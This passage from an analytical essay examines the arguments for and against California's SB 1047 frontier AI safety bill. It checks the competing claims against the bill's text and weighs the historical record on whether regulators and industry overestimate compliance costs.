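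Supporters also said that SB 1047 was a light burden because large developers had already promised to do most of what it required. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill was urgently needed, since a rule that changes little would add little protection. The best answer is that a company may later want to break its promises, so a law that adds little burden in ordinary years may still prevent a disaster by holding the company to them.

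Another of the professors' arguments is weak. They wrote that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a developer whose models will never hurt anyone would still have to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers.

### Trust and public support

Bengio expected SB 1047 to strengthen public confidence in AI at a time when people doubted that companies were acting responsibly. Wiener warned that the industry could lose its "license to experiment" if trust collapsed. Anthropic suggested more direct benefits, saying that its safety research had repeatedly helped its other research and that good security protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public. These effects are plausible, but the letters contain no measurements of trust or investment under comparable rules.

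Supporters had figures on public opinion. Gandhi reported that 66 percent of California voters did not trust technology companies to put AI safety first, and that 82 percent backed the bill's core provisions. A press release from the bill's sponsors, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, put support for the bill at 77 percent and listed unions, Hollywood artists and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies as backers.

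Campaigners supplied both sets of numbers, and support for provisions described in a sentence or two may shrink once people hear about the costs. Popularity is also poor evidence that a rule will work, because few voters can judge how to test whether a model would help someone make bioweapons. Bengio made a better case for involving the public, arguing that a democratic process should decide how much risk is acceptable because otherwise the most reckless company will decide for everyone.

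### "Other industries have safety rules"

Bengio and his co-signers argued that industry and governments had made aircraft and medicines "remarkably safe" by deliberate effort, and blamed relaxed oversight for Boeing's failures. They added that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) claim that no field with major public implications has flourished without a regulatory framework. They note that in 1959 an airline passenger in the United States or Canada ran a 1-in-25,000 risk of a fatal crash on each departure. The recent risk in the United States and Europe is about 1 in 29 million.

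The argument is weak because its users choose which industry to compare with AI. Aviation has mandatory testing before release, but ordinary software has almost no safety rules in advance and grew into one of the world's largest industries. Hairdressers are an especially poor choice, since the economists who criticise occupational licensing, whose research Broughel relied on, think such trades have too many rules. In his essay, Amodei lists drugs among the best analogies for AI, but he also complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process and warns agencies against "excessive skepticism".

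Even a well-chosen industry is weaker evidence than supporters want. Flying became safer partly because engines, radar and pilot training improved, so regulators don't deserve all the credit for the fall in crashes. Many famous safety laws also followed disasters. Congress tightened drug testing in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. That history supports regulating after harm occurs, but SB 1047's supporters wanted to act before it.

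Supporters' best reply is to choose precedents by the products' characteristics. Legislators have usually required testing before release where a product can kill many people, its victims include people who never chose to use it, and buyers cannot judge its safety themselves. Aircraft, unlike blenders, meet these conditions. The precedent is relevant if frontier models meet them too, but supporters first have to show that the models are that dangerous. The thalidomide case can also favour early rules, because American regulators withheld approval of the drug under a law already in force, which spared the country most of the harm.

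### "They argue like tobacco companies"

Jones and Sunderland (2025), two staff members at the political reform group Issue One, give the fullest recent statement of the tobacco comparison. Their *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* describes a common sequence in which an industry denies harm, distorts the evidence and delays oversight. In 1954, cigarette makers pledged to protect public health and set up a research committee whose studies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Jones and Sunderland see modern parallels in Google's internal review of research papers on "sensitive topics" and in its grants to European news organisations. The number of grants rose from 22 in 2015 to 276 in 2016, while the EU was pursuing the company over competition and copyright, and fell once the disputes ended.

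This evidence, if accurate, shows that Google had a motive to influence researchers and journalists. It doesn't show whether SB 1047 would have hurt start-ups, since a company with a bad motive can still be right about costs. Most of the examples also concern social media and search, not frontier AI. In the most striking quotation, the former Facebook executive Tim Kendall says the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook", but he was talking about making the product addictive, not about lobbying.

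The comparison fits some opponents much better than others. Cigarette makers denied a danger that their own scientists had found, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published warnings about their models, which Wiener quoted as evidence for his bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, instead accuses companies of changing their position when politics allows. It notes that Sam Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress and was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later.

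Arguments about motive apply to supporters too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, advised "healthy skepticism" about Amodei's policy views because of his financial stake in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work, paid for a fellowship programme that Jones and Sunderland themselves list among Big Tech's tactics.

The strongest version of the tobacco argument is that a self-interested claim deserves little weight when only the speaker can check it, and technology companies control much of the data that outsiders would need to check theirs. This is a good reason to discount a developer's private estimate of its compliance costs and to require disclosure, but not to dismiss an argument that anyone can check.

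### Forecasts and Hirschman's types

According to Lozada's *How to Strangle Democracy While Pretending to Engage in It* (2022), Hirschman considered the imminent-danger argument the most powerful one on the left in the 1980s. Much of the case for AI safety rules also depends on it, since three of the nine arguments are versions of it and are largely right or wrong together. Hirschman recommended weighing the dangers of acting against those of not acting, and remembering that the worst does not always happen.

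| Supporters' argument | What should happen if it is right | Hirschman's type |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is near | Within a few years, models give real help with weapons or cyberattacks, and serious incidents follow | Imminent danger |
| Irreversible harm justifies acting before proof | Damage continues after developers withdraw or correct a model, while legislators can repeal needless rules | Imminent danger |
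| Waiting will be too late | Models advance faster than legislatures act, and rules written after a disaster are harsher or work less well | Imminent danger |
| Companies in a race need a common rule | Developers cut safeguards when rivals pull ahead, and keep them when a law binds everyone | None: concerns incentives |
| Voluntary promises fail | Companies drop, weaken or miss commitments that become costly | None: concerns company conduct |
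| Other dangerous industries have safety rules | Legislators come to regulate AI in the same way, and harm falls | History on one's side, loosely |
| Good rules build trust and help innovation | Use of AI and investment hold up better where rules exist | Synergy illusion |
| The public supports rules | Support survives neutral wording and a mention of the costs | History on one's side, loosely |
| Opponents behave like tobacco companies | Internal documents show that companies knew of dangers they denied | None: concerns motive |

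Jones and Sunderland end by arguing that history is on their side, claiming that in every earlier industry the truth came out and regulation restored some balance.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Supporters of AI regulation disagree about what it is for. Some mainly fear a disaster from future models. Others point to harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and sexual deepfakes, and regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares one manifesto from each camp with one from the opposing side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents the first camp and wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligent AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the second and wants affected communities to shape technology and to be free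 to refuse it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, represents those who want AI to develop without restraint.

The paper reports that all three authors treat the future as settled unless people take one decisive course: a halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and grassroots resistance for DAIR. This pattern resembles Hirschman's imminent-danger argument and also appears among opponents of regulation. But three texts cannot represent three movements, and MIRI is a poor representative of the people who backed SB 1047. Wiener said extinction was not his focus, and his bill would have let developers keep building larger models.

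The disagreement had practical consequences in 2024, when Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed SB 1047. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that California considers bills one at a time. He listed nine others on subjects such as election deepfakes and automated decisions, and said some of the companies fighting his bill were also fighting some or all of those.

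His answer is fairly strong for a legislature that was still considering some 30 AI bills. It is weaker for a summit or a new government institute with one agenda and a limited budget, which are the AI Now Institute's main examples. AI Now argues that concern about existential risk drew officials closer to the industry, because the American and British safety institutes developed their testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Yet AI Now also attacked technology companies for opposing SB 1047. Some academics also set the disagreement aside. Those who signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* held "differing views about the bill and the risks", but all wanted Newsom to sign it.

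Supporters who focus on present harms can more easily answer the charge that AI risks are speculative. Eguiluz and colleagues cite a faked recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 election, and faked sexual images of schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. These cases justify rules on deepfakes, but they are weak evidence that a model will help someone build a pathogen.

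The two camps also tend to want different laws. Rules against discrimination or deepfakes usually govern particular uses of AI, and Andrew Ng and the California Chamber of Commerce urge legislators to take that approach instead of regulating models. Anthropic replies that a chatbot able to write code, summarise documents and answer chemistry questions has no single use to regulate. It adds that the underlying model is the easiest thing for a government to track, since training one takes chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

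## How to test a stock argument against what happened

Most of the forecasts that opponents and supporters made can be tested only against later events. But much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what the bill contained, which a reader could check in an afternoon by reading it.

Disputes over safety rules mix three kinds of claim. A textual claim describes what a bill contains, such as whom it covers or what penalty it sets, and anyone can check it immediately by reading the bill. A prediction describes what will follow if the bill passes. A value judgement weighs one outcome against another, for example by deciding how much delay in progress is worth accepting to lower the risk of disaster. Evidence can inform a value judgement but can't settle it.

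A single sentence can combine a textual claim, a prediction and a value judgement. Andreessen Horowitz headed one part of its August 2024 letter to Wiener "SB 1047 will burden startups because of its arbitrary and shifting thresholds". The claim that the bill covered start-ups is textual, and the claim that its thresholds would come to catch many more of them is a prediction. "Arbitrary" is mostly a value judgement, since any numerical limit separates cases that are nearly alike.

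### Could developers go to jail for mistakes?

When the firm wrote, the current version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was dated July 3. That version required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify every year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

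According to Transformer, Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. This was false. Brookings explains that perjury in California requires stating something as true while knowing it is false, so an honest failure of foresight is not a crime. An earlier draft of the bill also protected developers who wrongly certified a model as harmless in good faith, if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied.

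Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim that holds up better. In its introduction to an interview with Midha, the firm warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could mean jail for perjury, which is true if the misrepresentation is deliberate. In its August letter, the firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". It still worried that an officer could be prosecuted for leaving out some remote danger, but a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the certificate was false.

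Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even less often, though some critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor. So the firm was right that the bill created criminal liability, but Y Combinator was wrong about what conduct it covered. We can't tell from the bill's text how much a small chance of prosecution would have frightened executives, because that is a prediction.

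### Did the bill cover start-ups?

The July text covered developers who trained a model above the 10^26-operation and $100 million thresholds. It also covered those who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, using at least 3×10^25 operations. The text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so Andreessen Horowitz was literally correct that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs".

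At first, the computing threshold would have had much the same effect as a minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3×10^25 cost about $30 million, which few start-ups would spend on modifying someone else's model. But computing gets cheaper, and from 2027 a new state agency could have changed the fine-tuning threshold, so the missing minimum was a real flaw that would have become more serious over time.

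The firm wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The July text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold. A start-up that made smaller changes had no duties, and the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy. Brookings points out the same misreading.

Two of the firm's other facts also don't support its argument. It noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it on computing power for one model. The firm also counted three existing models above the 3×10^25 threshold, which were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning. The companies had trained these models from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied, and no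 publicly released model had reached it.

Opponents had a better case on the bill's indirect effects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that an original developer could vouch for copies that others had fine-tuned with almost a third as much computing power as the original training. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after the equivalent of about 200,000 tokens. A company that released its model freely would have had reason to worry, and start-ups depend on such releases.

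### The shutdown clause and other disputed wording

Opponents were also right about the wording of the "kill switch". In his July letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that developers need not be able to shut down models that had left their possession. As Andreessen Horowitz pointed out, the July text applied that limit to copies and modified versions, but not to "a covered model" itself. Brookings calls the wording ambiguous, because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative and so fell under the limit. In August legislators extended the limit explicitly to covered models.

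The firm also complained that the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety without explaining the phrase. The July text explained only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". That gave developers little guidance, but it was enough to refute opponents such as the R Street Institute coalition, who said developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models.

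The firm believed a company could escape the bill by leaving California, and Wiener denied it. The bill's text did not settle the question. The July version defined a developer without mentioning where it was located or whether it did business in the state, so a court would have had to decide.

### How much a familiar prediction is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate Hirschman's complaint about arguments people make by habit. If companies leave after 5 of 25 fights over safety rules, a listener should put the chance of departures at 20 percent before hearing any argument.

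| Sign (invented figures) | Seen in the 5 fights where companies left | Seen in the 20 fights where they stayed | Chance of departures once the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents predict departures | 5 | 18 | 5 of 23, about 22 percent |
| A company signs a lease elsewhere | 4 | 1 | 4 of 5, or 80 percent |

Opponents predicted that companies would leave in every fight where companies did leave, but also in 18 of the 20 where they stayed. Hearing that prediction therefore raises the estimated chance of a departure by only about two percentage points, whereas a signed lease raises it to 80 percent.

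The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. The ratio is about 1.1 for the prediction (100 percent divided by 90 percent) and 16 for the lease (80 percent divided by 5 percent). Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The odds of departure start at 1 to 4, so the lease raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

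By the same arithmetic, supporters' warnings carry little information if they call disaster imminent in every fight. A test showing that a particular model can break into a power company's network is much more informative. Repetition adds almost nothing when speakers copy each other. The R Street coalition's letter and NVCA's contained an identical sentence about the economy, so a legislator who had read it in the first letter learned no more about the economy from reading it in the second.

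A specific sign also has to relate to the rule in dispute. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple's decision to hold back AI features in Europe as a warning about SB 1047. According to the headline the firm cited, the cause was the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition rather than AI safety.

### Four traps in reading the record

Bills change after opponents lobby against them, so opponents' predictions often describe a different law from the one that takes effect. Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March 20 and August 22, 2024, according to the dates on the July text and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The California Legislature's final text replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary statement and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied. It set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and exempted safety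 protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which Andreessen Horowitz had feared would expose trade secrets. Anthropic had suggested some of the August changes, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

If that bill had become law and done no damage, opponents could have credited their lobbying, and supporters could have said the warnings were false. A fair test compares each prediction with the version of the bill the forecaster had read.

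Amendments can also make a bill stricter. In June the Assembly committee accepted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about an exemption for harmless models. To claim it, a developer had to vouch that a model was harmless before training it, though only training could reveal what the model could do. The committee resolved this by removing the exemption, which put every covered model under the bill's full duties.

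Predictions about a bill's effects cannot be tested if the bill never becomes law. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quoted the OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted that if SB 1047 passed, the "stifling of AI progress that critics doomsay about will fail to materialize". Because of the veto, neither his forecast nor Stoica's opposite one about Chinese models can be tested.

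Vetoes and defeats also distort the record, because the bills that survive tend to be milder. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and a year later he signed SB 53. If complying with SB 53 turns out to be cheap, that is weak evidence about what the audits, shutdown duties and release ban in SB 1047 would have cost or how much harm they would have prevented.

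Nobody can observe what would have happened in the same place without the rule. Wiener wrote that companies' predicted flight from California regulation "never works out that way", noting that the state's technology industry kept growing after its privacy law. But the industry might have grown faster without that law.

A better test compares companies just above a legal threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after the rule takes effect. This is hard for frontier AI because so few developers are above the thresholds. Supporters of regulation need a comparison too, because a year without incidents after a safety law may mean that the law worked or that there was no danger.

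People also choose historical cases that suit them. Andreessen Horowitz picked export controls on supercomputers, which aged badly, while Bengio and his co-signers picked aviation, which became very safe. Either could have found a case that supported the other side. The remedy is to decide which cases count, such as every safety rule that one agency issued in a given decade, before looking at how they turned out. The choice of cases also matters in the statistical dispute over whether forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high.

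### Motives and evidence

Someone with a motive to exaggerate will probably make a claim whether or not it is true. That pushes the likelihood ratio towards one, so the claim should barely change a listener's mind. The motive does not make the claim false, so concluding the opposite of whatever a lobbyist says is also an error.

For example, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the shutdown clause would devastate open-source AI. Lovely accused her of parroting Andreessen Horowitz's talking points and noted that the firm had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up. Her tie to the firm was a reason to check her claim, and anyone who checked would have found a drafting defect, which legislators fixed later that month.

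A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, because few people make one unless they believe it. Andreessen Horowitz's concession about perjury is therefore better evidence on that point than Wiener's insistence.

Speakers can also earn trust by citing evidence that others can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) measured how often people do this when they write to American regulators about AI. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after discarding mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had labelled by hand.

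Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups and universities cited about 2.3 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations used far more legal and government sources than businesses did, which may mean that businesses leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

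The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work most, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but they found no reliable difference between groups. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Only ten of them were businesses, and thirteen were civil society groups.

Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as "issue advocates", who narrow a regulator's choices, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. Their data support the first label better than the second. They counted sources without examining how commenters used them, and a group that cites twenty studies that all support the same side is still an advocate. They also did not separate opponents of a rule from its supporters, or check whether any claim was true. A company might cite nothing because its best evidence is in its own accounts.

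The paper also mentions a 2025 analysis of the science that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5 percent of the papers were cited by both political camps, so even a well-referenced argument may rest on evidence that the other side has never used.

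## Are the predicted costs right?

Opponents' arguments about cost mostly assume that compliance is expensive, and past rules offer better evidence on this than on any other point in the debate. Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to publish a cost estimate for each major rule before it takes effect. For a few dozen rules, researchers have later estimated what companies actually spent. Most of those rules concern pollution, workplace safety, cars and household appliances.

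### Industry's forecasts and the government's

The consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the first comparison of predicted and actual costs in 1980, for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They looked at what companies spent on equipment to meet five pollution rules of the 1970s. Industry had overestimated this spending for four of the rules and the EPA for three, according to *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011), a review by an EPA economist.

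In 1997 the economist Hart Hodges examined cost forecasts for twelve environmental and workplace rules. Every forecast was higher than the later figure, and eleven were more than double it. Simpson describes these as industry forecasts, but according to an article by Hodges and Eban Goodstein in The American Prospect, several came from consultants to the government, including those for asbestos, cotton dust and coke ovens. A few of the later figures were also forecasts, not actual spending. The twelve cases therefore can't show how much industry in particular exaggerates costs.

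In 1994, the car industry estimated that low-emission vehicles would cost an extra $788 each in California, while the state's regulators estimated $114. The regulators' own survey in 1998 found that the extra cost was $83. That figure appears in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a working paper for the think tank Resources for the Future. Apart from this example, the paper tests only regulators' forecasts.

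Harrington and colleagues called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within 25 percent of it. Their working paper covered 25 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of them, accurate for five and too low for two, and the evidence on the other six was unclear. (The paper's abstract gives six as too low, but that number is for the cost per unit of pollution removed.) In the published version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), forecasts were too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for three.

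In 1995 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the government's cost forecasts for eight rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Simpson reports that all the numerical forecasts proved too high, but Harrington and colleagues, working from the same review, found one accurate and one too low. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiled the largest collection, covering 47 federal rules, in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. Simpson counts 40 of these rules with comparable cost figures.

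| Study | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry and government | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 (as classified by Harrington and colleagues) | OSHA | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Mostly American regulators | 28 | 14 | 11 accurate or unclear | 3 |
| OMB, 2005 | Federal agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
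| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | British regulators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

In every count, government forecasts are too high more often than too low, but the pattern is weakest in the largest sample. The counts also overlap, since OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Researchers used whichever rules had data rather than a random sample, and economists like to study rules that let companies trade permits or pay a fee. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper were of that kind, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven of those.

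A regulator can correctly forecast the cost per factory, or unit cost, and still get the total cost wrong by miscounting factories. For EPA and OSHA rules in the working paper, unit cost estimates were too high six times, too low six times and about right seven times. Those agencies were fairly good at estimating the cost of a piece of equipment, but worse at predicting how much of it companies would install.

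### Vinyl chloride and sulphur dioxide

Two cases appear again and again in this debate, and only one of them is as dramatic as people make it.

Vinyl chloride is a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974 OSHA proposed to limit workers' exposure to one part per million. Its consultant said that companies could not meet that limit, and that even looser limits would cost plants making the gas $22 million a year and plants making the plastic $87 million. The president of Firestone's plastics division said the standard "puts the vinyl plastics industry on a collision course with economic disaster", but OSHA adopted it.

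Within a year of the rule, manufacturers had a commercial process for stripping leftover gas out of PVC, which cut exposure and improved production. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost of the strict limit at about $20 million a year, less than a fifth of the forecast for looser limits. PVC prices rose by about 6 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a different forecast, $1 billion in total, with the $228 million to $278 million that companies had spent. On either measure, the forecast was about four or five times too high. The forecasts came from the government's own consultant, so overestimates can come from regulators as well as manufacturers.

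The other case began with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which capped the sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit. Each station needed a permit for every ton, and companies could buy and sell permits. The price of a permit is a rough measure of what it costs to remove one more ton, because no company would pay more for a permit than it would cost to cut that ton itself. Early industry forecasts ran as high as $1,500 a ton, and the EPA predicted $750. Permits sold for $75 to $100 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999. Supporters of environmental rules have often cited the gap.

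Harrington and colleagues report the economist Dallas Burtraw's view that a fair comparison is between a forecast of about $250 and a price of about $125, which makes the error a factor of two, not ten. Some of that error came from railway deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to move and would have cut emissions without any new law. Engineers also found that older boilers could burn a blend with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, where forecasters had assumed 5 percent. Scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas, removed 95 percent of the sulphur instead of 80 to 85 percent.

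Forecasters did not overestimate total spending in the first phase. A 1990 forecast put it at $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies found $726 million and $832 million for 1995. Utilities had built many expensive scrubbers, and they cut emissions by more than the law required so that they could save permits for later.

### Why costs fall below forecasts

New techniques are the usual explanation, and both cases support it. Forecasters seldom allow for inventions, partly because an agency that may have to defend a rule in court needs to name an existing technology and show that companies can use it. Companies then choose something cheaper if they can find it. OSHA estimated that its 1987 formaldehyde limit would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, but it overlooked low-formaldehyde materials already on sale, and the foundries spent about $6 million.

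Delay also lowers costs. When industry protests and wins a postponement, engineers have more time to find a cheaper method, and the original forecast then looks far too high. Harrington and colleagues point out that the rule might have cost nearly as much as industry predicted if it had taken effect at once.

Agencies also weaken rules between the proposal and the final text. One study of twelve EPA rules found cost-saving changes in every one. Harrington and colleagues believe that agencies often fail to update their cost estimates after last-minute changes, though they had only anecdotal evidence. When that happens, the estimate is for a stricter rule than the one companies obeyed.

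Finally, actual costs can fall below predictions because some companies don't comply. OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million on the agency's 1976 coke oven rule, but they spent $5 million to $7 million. Goodstein and Hodges count this as an exaggerated forecast. The political scientist John Mendeloff, whose account Harrington and colleagues follow, attributes much of the gap to incomplete compliance, which also meant the public got less protection.

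The errors that remain in cost forecasts also tend to be overestimates. A company that sees a forecast far below its real costs will complain, and the agency will correct it, but nobody has the same reason to complain about a forecast that is far too high.

Costs can also exceed forecasts by a wide margin. Goodstein and Hodges found that cleaning up existing pollution usually costs more than expected. In 1972 the EPA estimated that new sewage treatment would cost $12.6 billion, but spending from 1972 to 1981 passed $160 billion. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) describes an EPA rule that required fuel companies to use more biofuel. In 2013, the credits that companies bought to comply cost as much as 1,400 percent more than the agency had forecast, partly because advanced biofuel plants took longer to build than it had assumed. Speculation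 caused part of the spike, but typical prices were also well above the forecast.

Even estimates made after a rule takes effect involve guesswork. According to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), the EPA now believes it overestimated the cost of its rule on mercury from power stations by billions of dollars. But many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, and cheap natural gas would have closed some of them anyway. The comparisons above also count mainly direct spending, leaving out managers' time and products that companies never develop. Some economic models put the full cost to society 30 to 50 percent above direct spending.

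### Simpson's objection

Simpson argues that nobody has shown government forecasts to be biased, meaning wrong on average, even though most are too high. He thinks neither of the two kinds of evidence researchers had offered establishes bias.

The first is the ratio of forecast to cost, which averages well above one. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the best forecast is 100. The ratio is 2 if the cost turns out to be 50, and about 0.67 if it turns out to be 150. These average 1.33, so the forecaster seems to overestimate by a third even though the forecast is right on average. This happens because the ratio divides by the actual cost, so a low cost raises it more than a high cost lowers it. Dividing cost by forecast instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

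The second kind of evidence is that more forecasts are too high than too low, but this can happen even if forecasts are right on average. If ten rules are each forecast to cost 100, and nine cost 80 while one costs 280, the total matches the forecast of 1,000 even though nine of the ten forecasts were too high. Real costs may well follow this pattern, because total cost is the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, both of which are uncertain, and occasionally both are large. In a simple model of this kind, Simpson calculates that about 59 percent of costs fall below the average.

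That percentage gives a way to test the counts. In OMB's sample, 28 forecasts missed by more than a quarter, and 16 of those (57 percent) were too high, about what Simpson's model predicts from unbiased forecasts. In Harrington and colleagues' published sample, 14 of 17 misses were too high. If each miss had a 60 percent chance of being too high, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in twenty, and Hodges's twelve out of twelve about one time in 500. These calculations wrongly assume that the cases are independent and fairly chosen, but they suggest that Simpson's point could explain the OMB count and probably can't explain Hodges's.

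Simpson then ran his own test on 18 rules with usable figures for both forecast and later cost. Eight were from the Netherlands, six from the United States, three from Britain and one from Canada. He fitted a straight line predicting the later cost from the forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should start at zero and have a slope of 1. His line started at −0.092 and had a slope of 0.948, with standard errors (the usual measure of uncertainty) of 0.132 and 0.084. Both results are close enough to the expected values that he could not rule out unbiased forecasts.

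The test is weak, though, because with that standard error the slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.13. The data are therefore also compatible with costs well below forecasts. Almost half the sample is Dutch, and Dutch forecasts were unusually good, with a combined total only 13 percent too high. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to reject a hypothesis on limited, noisy data is not a strong reason to accept it. He is more confident that the forecasts are inaccurate. Across the 18 rules, they ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to eleven times it.

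His objection doesn't make industry's forecasts more credible, because he left them out of the test on the grounds that companies have an incentive to overstate costs. The record gives fairly good reason to discount a cost estimate from a company that opposes a rule. It gives only weak reason to expect a government estimate to be too high, and no formula for correcting one.

### Benefits are misjudged too

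A rule that costs half as much as predicted is no better value than predicted if it also does half as much good. Resources for the Future later published nine case studies, covering 34 comparisons across 24 environmental rules. Morgenstern's summary of them reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Sam Batkins, a critic of regulators, counts the benefit forecasts in a Cato Institute article: of 22, ten were too high by at least 25 percent, six were about right and six were too low.

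If an agency overestimates how much factories emit, it will overestimate both the costs and the benefits of a rule, because it will expect companies to clean up more pollution than they actually do. Supporters who call a rule a success because it cost less than predicted therefore need to check whether it also achieved less.

The sulphur dioxide programme illustrates the risk. In 2002, during its second phase, almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply, according to a study Morgenstern reports. Trading had also moved emissions from the west to more crowded eastern areas, so the damage to health was several billion dollars greater than if each station had kept to its own allocation of permits. The researchers compared trading with another way of sharing out the same cuts, not with having no rule, so the programme may still have done far more good than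 harm.

### Forecasts for AI laws

OMB's review of predicted costs included a federal rule only if someone had estimated its costs and benefits after it had been in force for at least several years. By that standard, no AI safety law has a measured cost yet, because the oldest duties on frontier developers, in the EU, have applied for little more than a year. Any cost figure quoted by late 2026 is a forecast or an early impression.

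The EU and Britain have both published forecasts of what AI regulation would cost. The European Commission's forecast dates from its 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover the compliance costs OpenAI or Google should now expect for such models.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, is the most detailed work on American rules. It starts from official estimates. Of the rules it covers, the closest to a frontier AI law is one that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the largest models to report every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three trade groups said that estimate was much too low.

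Rinehart then asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. He did the same for two sets of rules under California's privacy law, which cover ordinary businesses.

| Rule | Official first-year hours per company | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting by frontier developers (proposed) | 333 | 280 | 380 to 1,140 |
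| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |

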